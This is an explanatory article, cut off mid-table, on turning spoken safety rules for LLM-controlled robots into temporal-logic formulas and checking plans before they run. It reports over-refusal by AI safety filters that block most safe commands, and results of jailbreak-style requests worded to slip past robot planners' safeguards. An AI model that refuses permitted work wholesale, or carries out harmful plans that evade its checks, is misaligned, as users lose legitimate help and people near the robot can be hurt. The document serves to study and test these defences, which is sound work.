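# Safety rules and preferences given to robots in words, and how robot plans are checked before they run

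## What it means to give a robot rules and wishes in words

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences that kept people at a safe distance. Collaborative robots share a bench or a room with people, so their safety has to come from light construction, limits on speed and force, and software. Engineers once had to specify each of a robot's movements in advance. Today a person can describe the job in ordinary language, and a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from text to produce text and code, turns the description into robot actions. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected the model GPT Astra to a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the robot had to fetch medicine after someone remarked that they had forgotten it. A request like that gives the robot a goal but almost no detail about how to reach it.

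A person at a workbench might ask a robot arm to hand them a screwdriver handle first, and tell it not to let the tip hit them. Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024) ran the handle-first handover on a real arm in *Text2Interaction*. The instruction about the tip spells out something most people would take for granted.

When a robot hands a person a screwdriver, the handover is the task, and it succeeds once the tool is in the person's hand. Keeping the tip off the person is a constraint, a condition the robot must never break, whatever it would gain by doing so. A scratch is unacceptable even if the handover takes half the time. The direction of the handle is a preference, a wish about how the robot does the task, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. A handle twenty degrees off is a little worse than one that points straight at the person, but the handover is still decent.

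You can't tell from an instruction's grammar whether it is a constraint or a preference. Thumm and colleagues told their robot to "make sure the handle is pointing towards me", which sounds like an order, but their system treated it as a preference. That seems right for most people at a workbench, though it might need to be a constraint for someone who cannot see the tool well. Safety constraints and preferences also overlap physically but are not the same. An arm can present the handle perfectly and still sweep the tip across the person's wrist on the way, or it can offer the tip first, slowly, and touch nobody.

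### Three levels of software

Robot software usually works in layers, and different parts of the request belong to different layers. The top layer is the task plan, which sets out what the robot should do as an ordered list of actions, such as picking up the screwdriver, turning it and handing it over. Each action is a primitive, one of a fixed set the robot can perform, and the software fills in numbers such as a grasp position.

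Below it is the motion level, where the planner chooses where the gripper closes and which path the arm takes. If the gripper closes around the handle, the wish can no longer be met, because the person can only take hold of the shaft. The lowest level, control, determines how fast, how softly and how precisely the robot moves. It includes the safety controller, the software that limits speed, force or distance to people, whatever the plan contains.

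Thumm and colleagues had an LLM turn a single instruction into output for all three levels: a list of primitives, a set of short programs that score possible motions, and settings for the safety controller. The LLM had the least freedom over the settings, because it picked from ready-made sets of limits, including sets for high-risk scenes, for beginners and for experts. The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives a legal reason to keep that choice narrow, because it forbids a machine or its operators from changing the machine's settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. On that reading, a spoken wish for a quicker handover may change how the robot moves only within its existing limits.

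Many humanoid robots have a related division under other names. A "System 2" model interprets images and instructions, a learned "System 1" model turns the result into commands, and a "System 0" controller coordinates the body. Huh and colleagues removed System 1 and let GPT Astra call ready-made skills for navigating, picking and opening drawers. The division varies between designs, but every robot needs an answer to each of the three questions before its arm moves.

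The robot can break the rule about the tip at more than one of these levels. It can do the steps in a bad order, take a bad path even when the order is good, or follow a good path too fast when the person leans in.

### Hazard, harm and fright

Safety engineers describe danger as a chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft second edition of the international standard ISO 12100, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. The 2010 edition remains in force for now. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a further draft from the German standards body, was open for comment until September.

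The tip of a screwdriver is a hazard, but it does no harm while it lies in a drawer. The hazardous situation begins when the robot's arm carries the tip to a place where a hand could meet it, and the harm is a puncture wound. The usual first step is to remove the hazard, but a screwdriver needs its tip to work. A rule in words mostly acts on the hazardous situation, by keeping the hand and the moving tip apart.

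Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) turn this chain into a formal test in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. A command counts as safe if the robot, while carrying it out, never enters any of the hazardous situations foreseeable for that command, room and person. Because the test covers only foreseeable situations, it cannot catch a danger that nobody has listed.

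A robot that never moves always passes this test, but it is useless. Software can come close to this by blocking most safe commands along with the unsafe ones. Obi and colleagues tested several systems on a benchmark that included 100 unsafe commands and 83 safe ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general-purpose model instructed to act as a safety filter, blocked every unsafe command but let through only 10 of the safe ones. GPT-4o in the same role also blocked every unsafe command, and let through 43 of the safe ones. ISO's draft excludes this kind of safety because it ties a machine's safety to its ability to perform its intended function with the risk adequately reduced.

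A motion can also be harmless and still unwelcome. Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish physical safety from perceived safety and report experiments in which unexpected robot motion startled people into involuntary movements. Speed and distance both seem to matter. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) collects studies that link a robot's speed to people's arousal, the hazard they perceive and how safe they feel, and treats the distance between robot and person as another influence. In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study with a four-legged robot, participants found it threatening when the robot switched to the opposite direction. One complained that its motion seemed unpredictable because it sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking.

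It is less clear how much familiarity helps with this. Hamad and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly got used to a robot's motions. In *Safe Spot*, though, people who had met such a robot in person rated its safety slightly lower than people who had only seen it in videos (3.3 versus 3.5).

Sources differ on whether a fright counts as harm. A brief scare hardly qualifies under ISO's definition. The European Union's regulation is broader and requires manufacturers to prevent psychological stress from interaction with a machine as well as dangerous contact. Obi and colleagues also include fear and intimidation among their hazards. A fright can also lead to physical injury, since a person who flinches may jerk a hand into the tip of a screwdriver the robot is holding.

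### Writing a rule so that a computer can check it

People understand "Don't let the tip hit me" well enough, but a computer needs a version with exactly one meaning. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order in time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that LTL starts from propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot holds the screwdriver". Which propositions are true changes as the robot acts, so its whole run can be written as a sequence of snapshots, each listing the propositions true at that point. An LTL formula divides all possible sequences into those that satisfy it and those that do not.

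Statements about a single snapshot use the familiar connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). Three more operators express conditions over time.

- G means "always". "Never go into the nursery" becomes G ¬nursery, which holds if the robot is outside the nursery in every snapshot.
- F means "eventually". "Put the milk back in the fridge" becomes F milk_in_fridge, and one snapshot with the milk in the fridge is enough.
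- U means "until". "Keep the oven door shut until the oven is off" becomes door_shut U oven_off.

U is stricter than the English word "until". The formula about the oven requires the oven to turn off at some point, but a person who says the sentence may mean only that the door stays shut until then. The other two operators can be defined from U. F p is shorthand for "true U p", and G p is shorthand for ¬F ¬p, "at no point not p".

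A small slip in notation can change a rule completely. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a mobile robot has to avoid an epoxy-coated floor, but the formula contains ¬G epoxy, which only forbids the robot from staying on the epoxy forever. The rule they describe in words should be written as G ¬epoxy.

For the screwdriver, the task and the constraint together are written F handed_over ∧ G ¬tip_touches_person. The wish about the handle is harder to express this way because a proposition has to be true or false. Somebody would have to choose a cut-off, say thirty degrees, and a handle at thirty-one degrees would then fail as badly as one that points at the wall. Other logics can measure by how much a behaviour meets or misses a condition. Tumova and colleagues also distinguish between a planner that must satisfy a formula while it optimises something else, such as time or energy, and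 a planner that tries to satisfy the formula as far as it can. The same formula can therefore be a constraint or a preference, depending on which problem the engineer sets.

### An automaton and a three-step plan

To check a plan against a formula, software builds an automaton from the formula. This is a diagram of states and transitions that tracks, step by step, whether the plan still satisfies the formula. Suppose the person adds, "don't come near me until the tip points away from me", or ¬near U tip_away. The automaton for this rule needs three states (waiting, satisfied and violated) and starts in waiting. The software updates it with the new snapshot after each step of the plan. If the tip points away, the automaton moves to satisfied and stays there. If the arm is near the person and the tip does not point away, it moves to violated and stays there. Otherwise it remains in waiting.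 The automaton accepts a plan that ends in satisfied.

| Plan | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up, turn, hand over | waiting | satisfied | satisfied | accepted |
| pick up, hand over, turn | waiting | violated | violated | rejected |
| pick up, wait, wait | waiting | waiting | waiting | rejected |

The plan that only waits endangers nobody, but it fails because U requires the tip to point away at some stage. The automaton would also accept a longer version of the accepted plan, in which the arm turns the tip away, approaches, and then turns the tip back towards the person. This is because the formula rules out nothing more once the automaton is in the "satisfied" state. The person probably meant G (near → tip_away), which requires the tip to point away whenever the arm is near.

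A handover ends, so an automaton for finite sequences is enough. For robots that patrol a building indefinitely, Tumova and colleagues use Büchi automata, which accept an infinite sequence if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. In the worst case, such an automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, though in practice it is usually much smaller.

### When a check can happen

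The earliest point at which to check is the command itself, before any plan exists. Obi and colleagues' system can authorise a command, reject it, or put it off and ask a question. It rejects an order to throw a knife at a person. If asked to bring "the bottle" from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, it asks a question, because the bottle's contents are unknown.

Next, still before the robot moves, the software checks the plan. It goes through the steps in order and predicts where the objects will be, what the gripper will hold and how far away people will be after each one. It then tests the rules against every predicted state. This can catch a handover that comes before the turn, but it cannot show whether the tip will pass over the person's wrist, because "hand over" is a single step and the plan contains no path.

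That requires checking each short stretch of motion just before the arm carries it out. The software can compare reachable sets, which are all the positions the robot or the person could occupy within a given time, and let the arm continue only if it could still stop before the two meet. One version of the safety controller that Thumm and colleagues used guarantees a complete stop before any contact. Two others permit contact at low speed or with low force, since a handover may well require contact. International standards set the numerical limits for robots near people.

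All of these are pre-execution checks, which test a command, a plan or a motion before the robot carries it out. A runtime monitor compares the rules with sensor readings during the action and stops the robot when a rule is about to be broken. The monitor of Obi and colleagues, however, tests its conditions only before and after each action, and blocks every further action after a violation. If a tip grazed a hand halfway through the handover, the contact would fall between two tests, so this kind of monitor does not replace the check on motion.

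### From sentence to movement

For the screwdriver, the whole path runs roughly as follows. Real systems merge some steps and skip others.

1. The person speaks, and a check on the command decides whether the robot should attempt the request at all.
2. Grounding links the words to particular things: "the screwdriver" to one object on the bench, "me" to one person. The software looks these up in the world model, its stored description of the objects, people and places around the robot.
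3. The constraint becomes an LTL formula. The preference becomes a preference function, a short program that scores an action from 0 to 1 for how well it fits what the person asked.
4. A planner or an LLM proposes a task plan, and an automaton accepts or rejects it.
5. The motion planner fills in the grasp and the path, guided by the preference function.
6. The safety controller checks each short stretch of motion and slows or stops the arm where necessary.
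7. The arm moves, and the runtime monitor keeps watch until the person has the screwdriver in hand.

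## Translating a stated rule into a formula

Software can test a plan against a rule like "don't let the tip hit me" only after the rule is translated into a formula. For a long time, the dependable way to do this was to limit what people could say. LTLMoP, a 2010 toolkit that Tumova and colleagues mention, accepted robot goals in structured English, a restricted form of English that maps onto logic. This makes the translation nearly mechanical, but people have to learn the permitted patterns and keep to them.

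Writing a request as a formula also helps when the task is impossible, because software can find the rule the request would break and report it to the person before the robot sets off. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) is about explaining in natural language why a robot cannot achieve a task.

Later researchers trained neural networks on sentences paired with formulas. The networks could handle less restricted English, but they worked only for the places in their training data. A new building with new landmarks required new examples and more training.

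### Four steps from sentence to formula

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced Lang2LTL in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*. The system avoids the retraining by handling the names in a sentence separately from its logic. They built it for navigation commands, such as going to a shop only after going to the bank. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) extended the same steps to household objects. One of their examples, "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the freezer," is close to this rule.

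The system starts with the sentence and a database of known things. In Lang2LTL, each entry in the database has a short identifier, a description, and a test that returns true or false for the current state of the world.

1. Find the phrases that name things. An LLM receives the sentence along with some worked examples, and copies out the phrases that refer to something in the robot's surroundings. Here it returns "the pie", "the fish" and "the freezer".
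2. Link each phrase to a known thing. Lang2LTL converts every phrase and every description into a list of numbers called an embedding, which comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the entry whose embedding best matches the phrase. "The fish" becomes salmon, and the three identifiers get the placeholders A, B and C.
3. Translate the sentence with the placeholders in it. "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" goes into a language model, and ¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C) comes out.
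4. Put the identifiers back. The result is ¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer).

The placeholders make the system portable. The translation model handles only a few letters and up to ten operators, not object or street names, so it can learn from examples collected anywhere. Liu and colleagues gathered 1,156 English commands covering 15 kinds of task and expanded them to 49,655 by swapping the letters.

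Linking is the weak point because the later steps accept whatever object it picks. In the original version of the pie example, the system links the word "fridge" to the freezer, which works only if the kitchen has no separate fridge. If two entries fit equally well, such as two branches of Starbucks, Lang2LTL picks one at random. It also doesn't handle pronouns, so it can't link "it" or "her" in "don't hand it to her" to anything.

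### Does the robot have to move the fish?

The formula for the pie uses U, also called strong until, which creates the same obligation as in the rule about the oven door. The robot must put the fish in the freezer at some point, although the person only said what it mustn't do before then. Weak until, written W, removes this obligation, so it also accepts a robot that never picks up the pie, even if it never puts the fish in the freezer.

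| What the robot does | With strong until (U) | With weak until (W) |
|---|---|---|
| freezes the fish, then picks up the pie | obeys | obeys |
| picks up the pie, then freezes the fish | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |
| freezes the fish and leaves the pie | obeys | obeys |
| wipes the counter and touches neither | breaks the rule | obeys |

Liu and colleagues define a W b as a U (b ∨ G a), where ∨ means "or". A casual reader is unlikely to notice the difference between a W b and a U b, because both can be read aloud as "the pie is not grabbed until the salmon is in the freezer".

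Strong until requires its second condition to hold eventually, and the robot can't avoid that obligation by postponing it indefinitely. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) sets out the version of LTL for sequences that end, in which "eventually" means by the last step. In the system of Yang and colleagues, a robot that stops acting must leave the automaton in an accepting state. If a rule about a fish uses strong until, a robot that wipes the counter and stops before the second condition holds has broken the rule, even if nobody asked it to touch the fish.

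For many commands, the choice between strong and weak until makes no difference. "Go to A, but only after visiting B" becomes F A ∧ (¬A U B). The robot has to reach A and can't do so before visiting B, so it must visit B under either until. A prohibition on its own doesn't require the robot to reach A, so the choice matters. Liu and colleagues use weak until for such prohibitions, such as avoiding a school until the robot has seen a bookstore. Yang and colleagues wrote the pie rule with strong until. The two papers share three authors, so even people who work with these formulas don't settle on one reading.

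In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, whether the command can be obeyed depends on the choice between strong and weak until. They told a four-legged robot not to go to the desk until it had been to the bookshelf, and not to go to the bookshelf until it had been to the desk. The robot aborted, and they counted this as the correct response to an impossible command. The command is impossible with strong until, which requires the robot to visit both places, but with weak until the robot can obey by visiting neither.

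Weak until seems the better default for a safety rule, because a prohibition shouldn't also require the robot to do extra work. But someone who states the rule while putting the robot in charge of the whole dinner may still expect the fish to end up in the freezer, and we can't tell from the wording alone whether they do.

### Distances and deadlines

In LTL, "keep your distance" can become G ¬too_close, but then somebody has to define "too close" elsewhere, out of sight of anyone who reads the formula. Signal temporal logic (STL), which dates from 2004, brings the measurement into the formula itself. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators can carry time limits. A rule to keep half a metre from a person is

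G (d ≥ 0.5)

where d is the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest part of the person's body.

STL can also express by how much a movement meets or breaks a rule, which Tumova and colleagues call robustness. For the half-metre rule, robustness is the smallest value of d − 0.5 over the whole movement. If the robot's closest approach is 0.62 metres, the robustness is 0.12. If it comes within 0.45 metres, the robustness is −0.05, and the negative value means the movement breaks the rule. A planner can choose the path with the highest robustness.

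Time limits go in brackets after the operator. "If you come within half a metre of me, back off within two seconds" becomes

G (d < 0.5 → F[0,2] d ≥ 0.5).

This rule is much looser than it may sound, since a robot could enter and leave repeatedly without breaking it. In *From Language to Logic*, Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026) propose a similar rule, that a flying robot must leave an area of grass within five seconds of entering it, and note that this permits frequent short visits. Another of their rules requires two metres of clearance from trees. They translated these rules by hand and assumed that the translation was correct.

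The extra detail makes STL formulas harder to analyse. Tumova and colleagues point out that questions about LTL formulas are generally decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle them, while questions about STL formulas generally are not. In practice, software often checks positions sampled at intervals. An arm moving at one metre per second, sampled ten times a second, could come up to five centimetres closer to a motionless person between two samples than at either of them. Faster sampling reduces this error.

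The formula also needs numbers that the stated rule may not give. "Not too close" could mean thirty centimetres or a metre, so a translator that writes 0.5 metres sets a distance that the person never specified.

Language models have struggled with this kind of translation. *T^3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) re-ran AutoTAMP, an earlier system in which an LLM translates instructions into signal temporal logic (STL) for a motion planner. With GPT-4o as the translator, most failures came from wrong formulas. Li and Zhao's own planner improved the success rate by 30 to 40%, presumably in part because it used formulas that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted and human annotators had checked.

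### Catching a wrong formula automatically

The easiest check is whether the formula is grammatical. Lang2LTL can enforce the grammar while the model writes the formula, by blocking any symbol that would break it. It also puts operators first, writing U a b instead of a U b, so that the formula needs no brackets. Blocking bad symbols helped a lot with kinds of formula that were missing from the training data. But in the models that Liu and colleagues trained for the task, the most common remaining error was a grammatical formula that matched none of the known patterns.

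Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, give an example of how little grammar guarantees. Asked to translate "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote

F (monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3

when the right answer was

F (monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3).

One bracket is in the wrong place. The first formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the first moment, so a robot that starts anywhere else violates it as soon as it starts.

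Their own system estimates how uncertain the model is. It builds the formula one piece at a time and asks GPT-4o for each piece ten times. If nearly all the answers agree, the model is probably confident. In an example with five answers, two name a red box, one a red package and one a green bottle, and the fifth is malformed. The system discards the malformed answer and treats "package" as another word for "box", so the red box gets 75% of the remaining answers and the green bottle 25%.

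Models can give the same wrong answer, so these percentages aren't probabilities of being right. To correct for this, the researchers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases with known answers. For each of 200 commands with known formulas, they recorded the lowest share of answers that the correct piece received at any step. They then set the cut-off low enough for the desired proportion of commands to clear it. For a 95% target, at least 191 of the 200 have to clear it.

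For a new command, the system keeps every candidate piece above the cut-off. If only one remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, the system repeats the procedure with a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the candidates that both models support. If there is still more than one, a person chooses. If the right piece isn't among the candidates, the person is supposed to stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

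The guarantee is

P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here ξ is the command, φ is the finished formula, and ≡ means that exactly the same plans satisfy both. The user picks α, so α = 0.05 gives a target of 95%. The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The new command comes from the same distribution as the 200 calibration commands, and independently of them.
- The person picks the right piece whenever it is on offer.
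- The number of queries per piece and the threshold for treating two words as synonyms stay as they were during calibration.

The 95% probability is an average over commands, so a difficult sentence may be much less likely than an easy one to be translated correctly. The chance of an error also grows with the number of rules. If a household gives its robot twenty rules, each with a 99% guarantee, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

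"Right" here means right according to whoever wrote the calibration answers. Sundarsingh and colleagues admit that one of their commands, about avoiding a region until the robot reaches a street while making a delivery, has two reasonable translations with different meanings. They chose one and counted the other as an error. Similarly, if the person who prepares the calibration set reads every "before" as strong until, the system will tend to make the robot move the fish, and this will count as a success under the guarantee.

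In tests on delivery and transport commands, the translations were right 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24% of the time for targets of 95%, 97% and 99%. Each target was tested in ten rounds of 20 new commands. A person had to help with at most 4% of the commands, compared with 30% to 36.5% without the second model.

They then kept the delivery commands for calibration but tested the system on other kinds of task, including interaction with people, which breaks the first assumption. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% for the same three targets, yet the system asked for help with only 3.5% to 6% of the commands. With a target of 95%, about one formula in five was wrong. This matters for a robot in a home, where people will eventually say something that the calibration set doesn't cover.

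### When a person checks the formula

Yang and colleagues run automatic checks and also have an expert read every formula before it goes into use, reasoning that checking a formula is easier than writing one. They cite *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people misread LTL. The study began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

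Greenman and colleagues first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, and used the results to identify people's mistakes. They then gave the most revealing questions to 57 more students, 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
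| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Reading formulas seems to be easier than writing them, but even researchers don't do it very reliably. The questions were chosen because they had confused people before, so error rates for everyday formulas may be lower.

Some of the reading errors could affect the pie rule. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, mistook U for weak until at least once when translating formulas into English. Two of the researchers did too, though each researcher saw only a few of the questions. A reviewer who made this mistake would approve ¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer) believing that the robot never had to put the salmon in the freezer.

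The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out "always". For a robot, that mistake would turn "never pick up the knife" into ¬is_grabbed(knife), which applies only to the first snapshot. The robot could pick up the knife one step later and still satisfy the formula.

Many users will never read LTL. A system can instead describe a possible run and ask whether it is acceptable. Greenman and colleagues suspect that some of their participants would have avoided mistakes if they had also had to give one run that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. For the pie, the system would only need to ask, "May I leave both of them where they are?" Users can answer that without knowing LTL, and their answer determines whether the formula should use U or W. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes LIMP, a system that goes some way towards this by making the robot's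 interpretation of an instruction available for inspection.

### The right logic about the wrong object

Accuracy figures for these systems vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how the commands name places. Liu and colleagues reported that Lang2LTL translated 81.83% of commands correctly in 21 cities that were new to it. Finding the phrases that name places and linking them to the map each worked about 98% of the time. But GPT-4 had written those phrases from the same map entries that the system then searched, which probably made the linking easier. Lang2LTL translated only 49.4% correctly on a set of city commands that other researchers had collected from crowd workers.

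Sundarsingh and colleagues later compared several translators on 182 of their delivery commands. Lang2LTL scored 82.87% when they added their own worked examples to its prompt and 53.53% without them. nl2spec, which normally lets a person correct parts of the translation, scored 73.16% with that option off. GPT-4o scored 87.4% by building the formula in pieces and always taking its most frequent answer, without a cut-off or help.

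*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) scores the logic and the names separately. It uses VLTL-Bench, a test set that covers traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse, each with a fixed vocabulary of actions and objects. A formula gets the first score if its logic is right, and the second only if every part also refers to the right action and object.

| System and score | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
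|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, logic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lang2LTL, logic and names | 73.6% | 59.0% | 38.8% |
| GinSign, logic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GinSign, logic and names | 98.3% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

Lang2LTL never got the logic wrong, but in the warehouse more than six in ten of its formulas named something incorrectly. Searching for similar text is unreliable there because people refer to items by words that don't resemble the names in the system.

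GinSign first uses a small language model to decide which action a phrase describes, from a list of four to seven. The vocabulary specifies what types of thing each action applies to, so the software can drop everything else before the model picks an object. If the phrase is about delivering something, the model chooses the item from a list of items and the destination from a list of places. This also prevents it from choosing a place as the item to deliver, or an item as the destination.

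GinSign does less well with words it hasn't seen. When tested on some warehouse vocabulary that had been held back from training, it scored 66.7 out of 100 for picking the right object, compared with 94.2 when it had trained on the full vocabulary. It also needs a vocabulary that stays fixed while it works, and it can't yet handle time limits or numbers, so it might link "me" to the right person but couldn't interpret "half a metre".

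## Finding the rules nobody stated, and refusing unsafe commands

Suppose someone tells a home robot to bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom. Software can translate the sentence correctly, identify the right bottle and person, and produce a plan that breaks no stated rule. The errand may still be dangerous, depending on whether the bottle holds water, beer or liquid medicine, and whether the person is a nurse or a three-year-old.

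Reading a command more carefully won't show whether it is safe if that depends on facts the command doesn't contain. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) shows this for factory machines. In one example, the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when the machine's light curtain, a protective sensor made of light beams, is clear, and unsafe when something blocks a beam. A program that receives only the command gets identical input in both situations, so if it always gives the same answer, it is right in exactly one of them. If it instead answers "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe situation and 1 − q in the unsafe one, so it still averages one right answer across the two.

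They then tested four language models on 15 such pairs and counted a pair only if both answers were right. Given the command alone, or the command and the machine's rules, no model got more than one pair right, and those successes came from random variation between runs. When the researchers added the machine's current readings, which make a right answer possible, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right.

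Ordinary accuracy would not have shown this. Given only the command, one model allowed everything and scored 34%, while another denied everything and scored 66%. The second scored about twice as high only because the test had about twice as many unsafe cases as safe ones.

To catch the problem with the bottle, a robot needs facts about the room and the person, and a way to derive rules from those facts.

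### RoboGuard: general rules applied to a map

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that derives rules from the robot's surroundings. Before the robot starts work, an engineer writes a few general rules in ordinary language and supplies a list of the robot's actions. The main experiments used three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

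While the robot works, RoboGuard receives the robot's world model as a graph. The nodes are regions, such as a stretch of corridor, and objects, including people. Edges connect adjoining regions to each other and each object to the region from which the robot can reach it.

A separate LLM takes the general rules one at a time, writes out how each applies to the current map, and then writes LTL formulas. It receives the rules, the map and the list of actions, but none of the user's text. A user who gets the planner to produce a harmful plan therefore cannot directly influence the model that writes the formulas.

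A drawback of this separation is that the model has to write rules for everything in the map that could matter, because it doesn't know what the user asked for. Ravichandran and colleagues mention a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon. A formula that keeps the robot away from the hammer blocks a carpenter's request as well as an attacker's.

The propositions in these formulas combine actions with places or objects. A robot that has only the action "goto" and a map with two regions gets two propositions, goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). If the map contains a construction area, the rule about hazardous areas might become

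G ¬goto(construction_area).

Some rules need more than a ban. A robot has to be able to pass through an exit, but shouldn't block it. The instructions to the rule-writing model suggest a pattern for this:

G (goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit)).

Whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later do something else. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with ∧ into one formula, φ_safe.

A plan is also a list of actions with places, so RoboGuard can compare it directly with φ_safe. It builds an automaton from φ_safe and feeds in the plan one step at a time. For example, a plan might send the robot to the corridor, then the construction area, then the desk. The automaton starts in an accepting state and stays there after the corridor. The construction area moves it to a non-accepting state that it can't leave, so it remains there after the desk, even though the desk is harmless. RoboGuard passes a plan on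 unchanged if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

If the last state isn't accepting, the algorithm returns φ_safe instead of the plan. The formula describes which behaviours are allowed but doesn't pick one, and even a robot that stands still satisfies G ¬goto(construction_area). Another part of the system has to find a plan that does the user's task and satisfies the formula, for instance by sending the violation back to the planner for another attempt.

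Matching actions to propositions also needs care. In the experiments, the robot's "inspect" action drives it to the region next to an object before it looks. If a ladder is in the construction area, inspect(ladder) takes the robot there without a "goto" in the plan, so the rule-writing model has to forbid inspect(ladder) separately.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this stage outputs only plans that comply with φ_safe, whatever plan it receives. This follows almost directly from the algorithm, which lets a plan through only if the automaton accepts it. The guarantee covers only the generated rules. If the model generates no rule about the construction area, a plan that crosses it passes, and the theorem still holds. The researchers note that safety depends on whether φ_safe matches what the designer would have considered safe in that place. It also depends on the map, since the model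 can't generate a rule about something the map leaves out.

RoboGuard can add rules as the map grows. In one trial with a real wheeled robot, the map contained no people at first, so there were no rules about people and the robot was free to explore. Once the robot found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept the robot from driving into that person.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with harmful requests worded to get past the planner's own safeguards. With RoboGuard, the robot carried out 2.3% of unsafe plans in simulation, down from 92.3%, and none in the real world, down from 100%. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas, because the automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives.

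The model wrote much better formulas when it reasoned in writing first. In a set of simulated office scenes, 4.3% of the harmful requests succeeded against the full system. That rose to 12.8% when the model wrote the formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when its output was also made more random.

RoboGuard also allowed every safe task. But these were tasks like looking at a plant, counting chairs or finding a lost computer, and few would take the robot near anything it should avoid. The result doesn't show how often RoboGuard would block a legitimate request that involves a hazard, such as fetching the carpenter's hammer.

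RoboGuard did less well in an outside test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it and five other safeguards in a household simulator under deliberate misuse, in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. Harm occurred in 23.85% of the unsafe episodes with RoboGuard, compared with 47.74% with no safeguard. One likely reason for the smaller improvement is that the simulated robot had 17 skills and could cause fires, electric shocks and poisonings, while RoboGuard's developers had worked with a robot that mostly drove around and looked at things. RoboGuard also added an average of 7.59 seconds to each safe task.

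RoboSafe, the safeguard that prevented the most harm in that test, let only 5.75% of unsafe episodes end in harm. But it also blocked 91% of the safe instructions, which would make the robot nearly useless.

### SafeGate: a table of hazards for each command

Obi and colleagues call their system SafeGate. Unlike RoboGuard, it examines the command itself, and it does so before any plan exists. An LLM receives the command, a description of the room, whatever information is available about the person, and a statement of what the robot can do. It then looks for hazards at three levels, each of which adds information:

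- The task level uses only the command.
- The deployment level adds the room, with its layout, objects and other people.
- The user level adds the person the robot is serving, including what nobody has told the system about them.

At each level, the model considers four categories of hazard, which the researchers adapted from safety standards for machinery and personal care robots. Physical hazards can injure people or damage things. Psychological hazards include fear and loss of privacy or dignity. Operational hazards arise when the task exceeds what the robot can safely do, and consequential hazards arise when the action succeeds but leaves something dangerous behind.

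The researchers don't print the full analysis of the command about the bottle, but the twelve cells might look like this:

| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | bottle breaks | none | wet bottle slips from the gripper | someone drinks the wrong thing |
| Deployment | glass lands near bare feet | robot enters a bedroom unannounced | several bottles in the fridge | fridge stays open |
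| User | contents harm this person | person wakes up frightened | person can't grip the bottle | a child keeps the bottle |

The model labels each hazard with its severity, whether the robot can prevent it, and how certain the model is. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones. Under its instructions, it must list unknown facts about the person and not assume these facts are harmless. Here it should at least list what is in the bottle and who is in the bedroom.

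Next, SafeGate matches each hazard to a template in a library. A template describes a general hazard, with blanks for the objects and people involved, and contains the conditions that prevent it. For example, a template for giving someone a substance would have blanks for the bottle and the recipient. Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates themselves.

The decision then follows from a fixed list of rules. SafeGate goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies.

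| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
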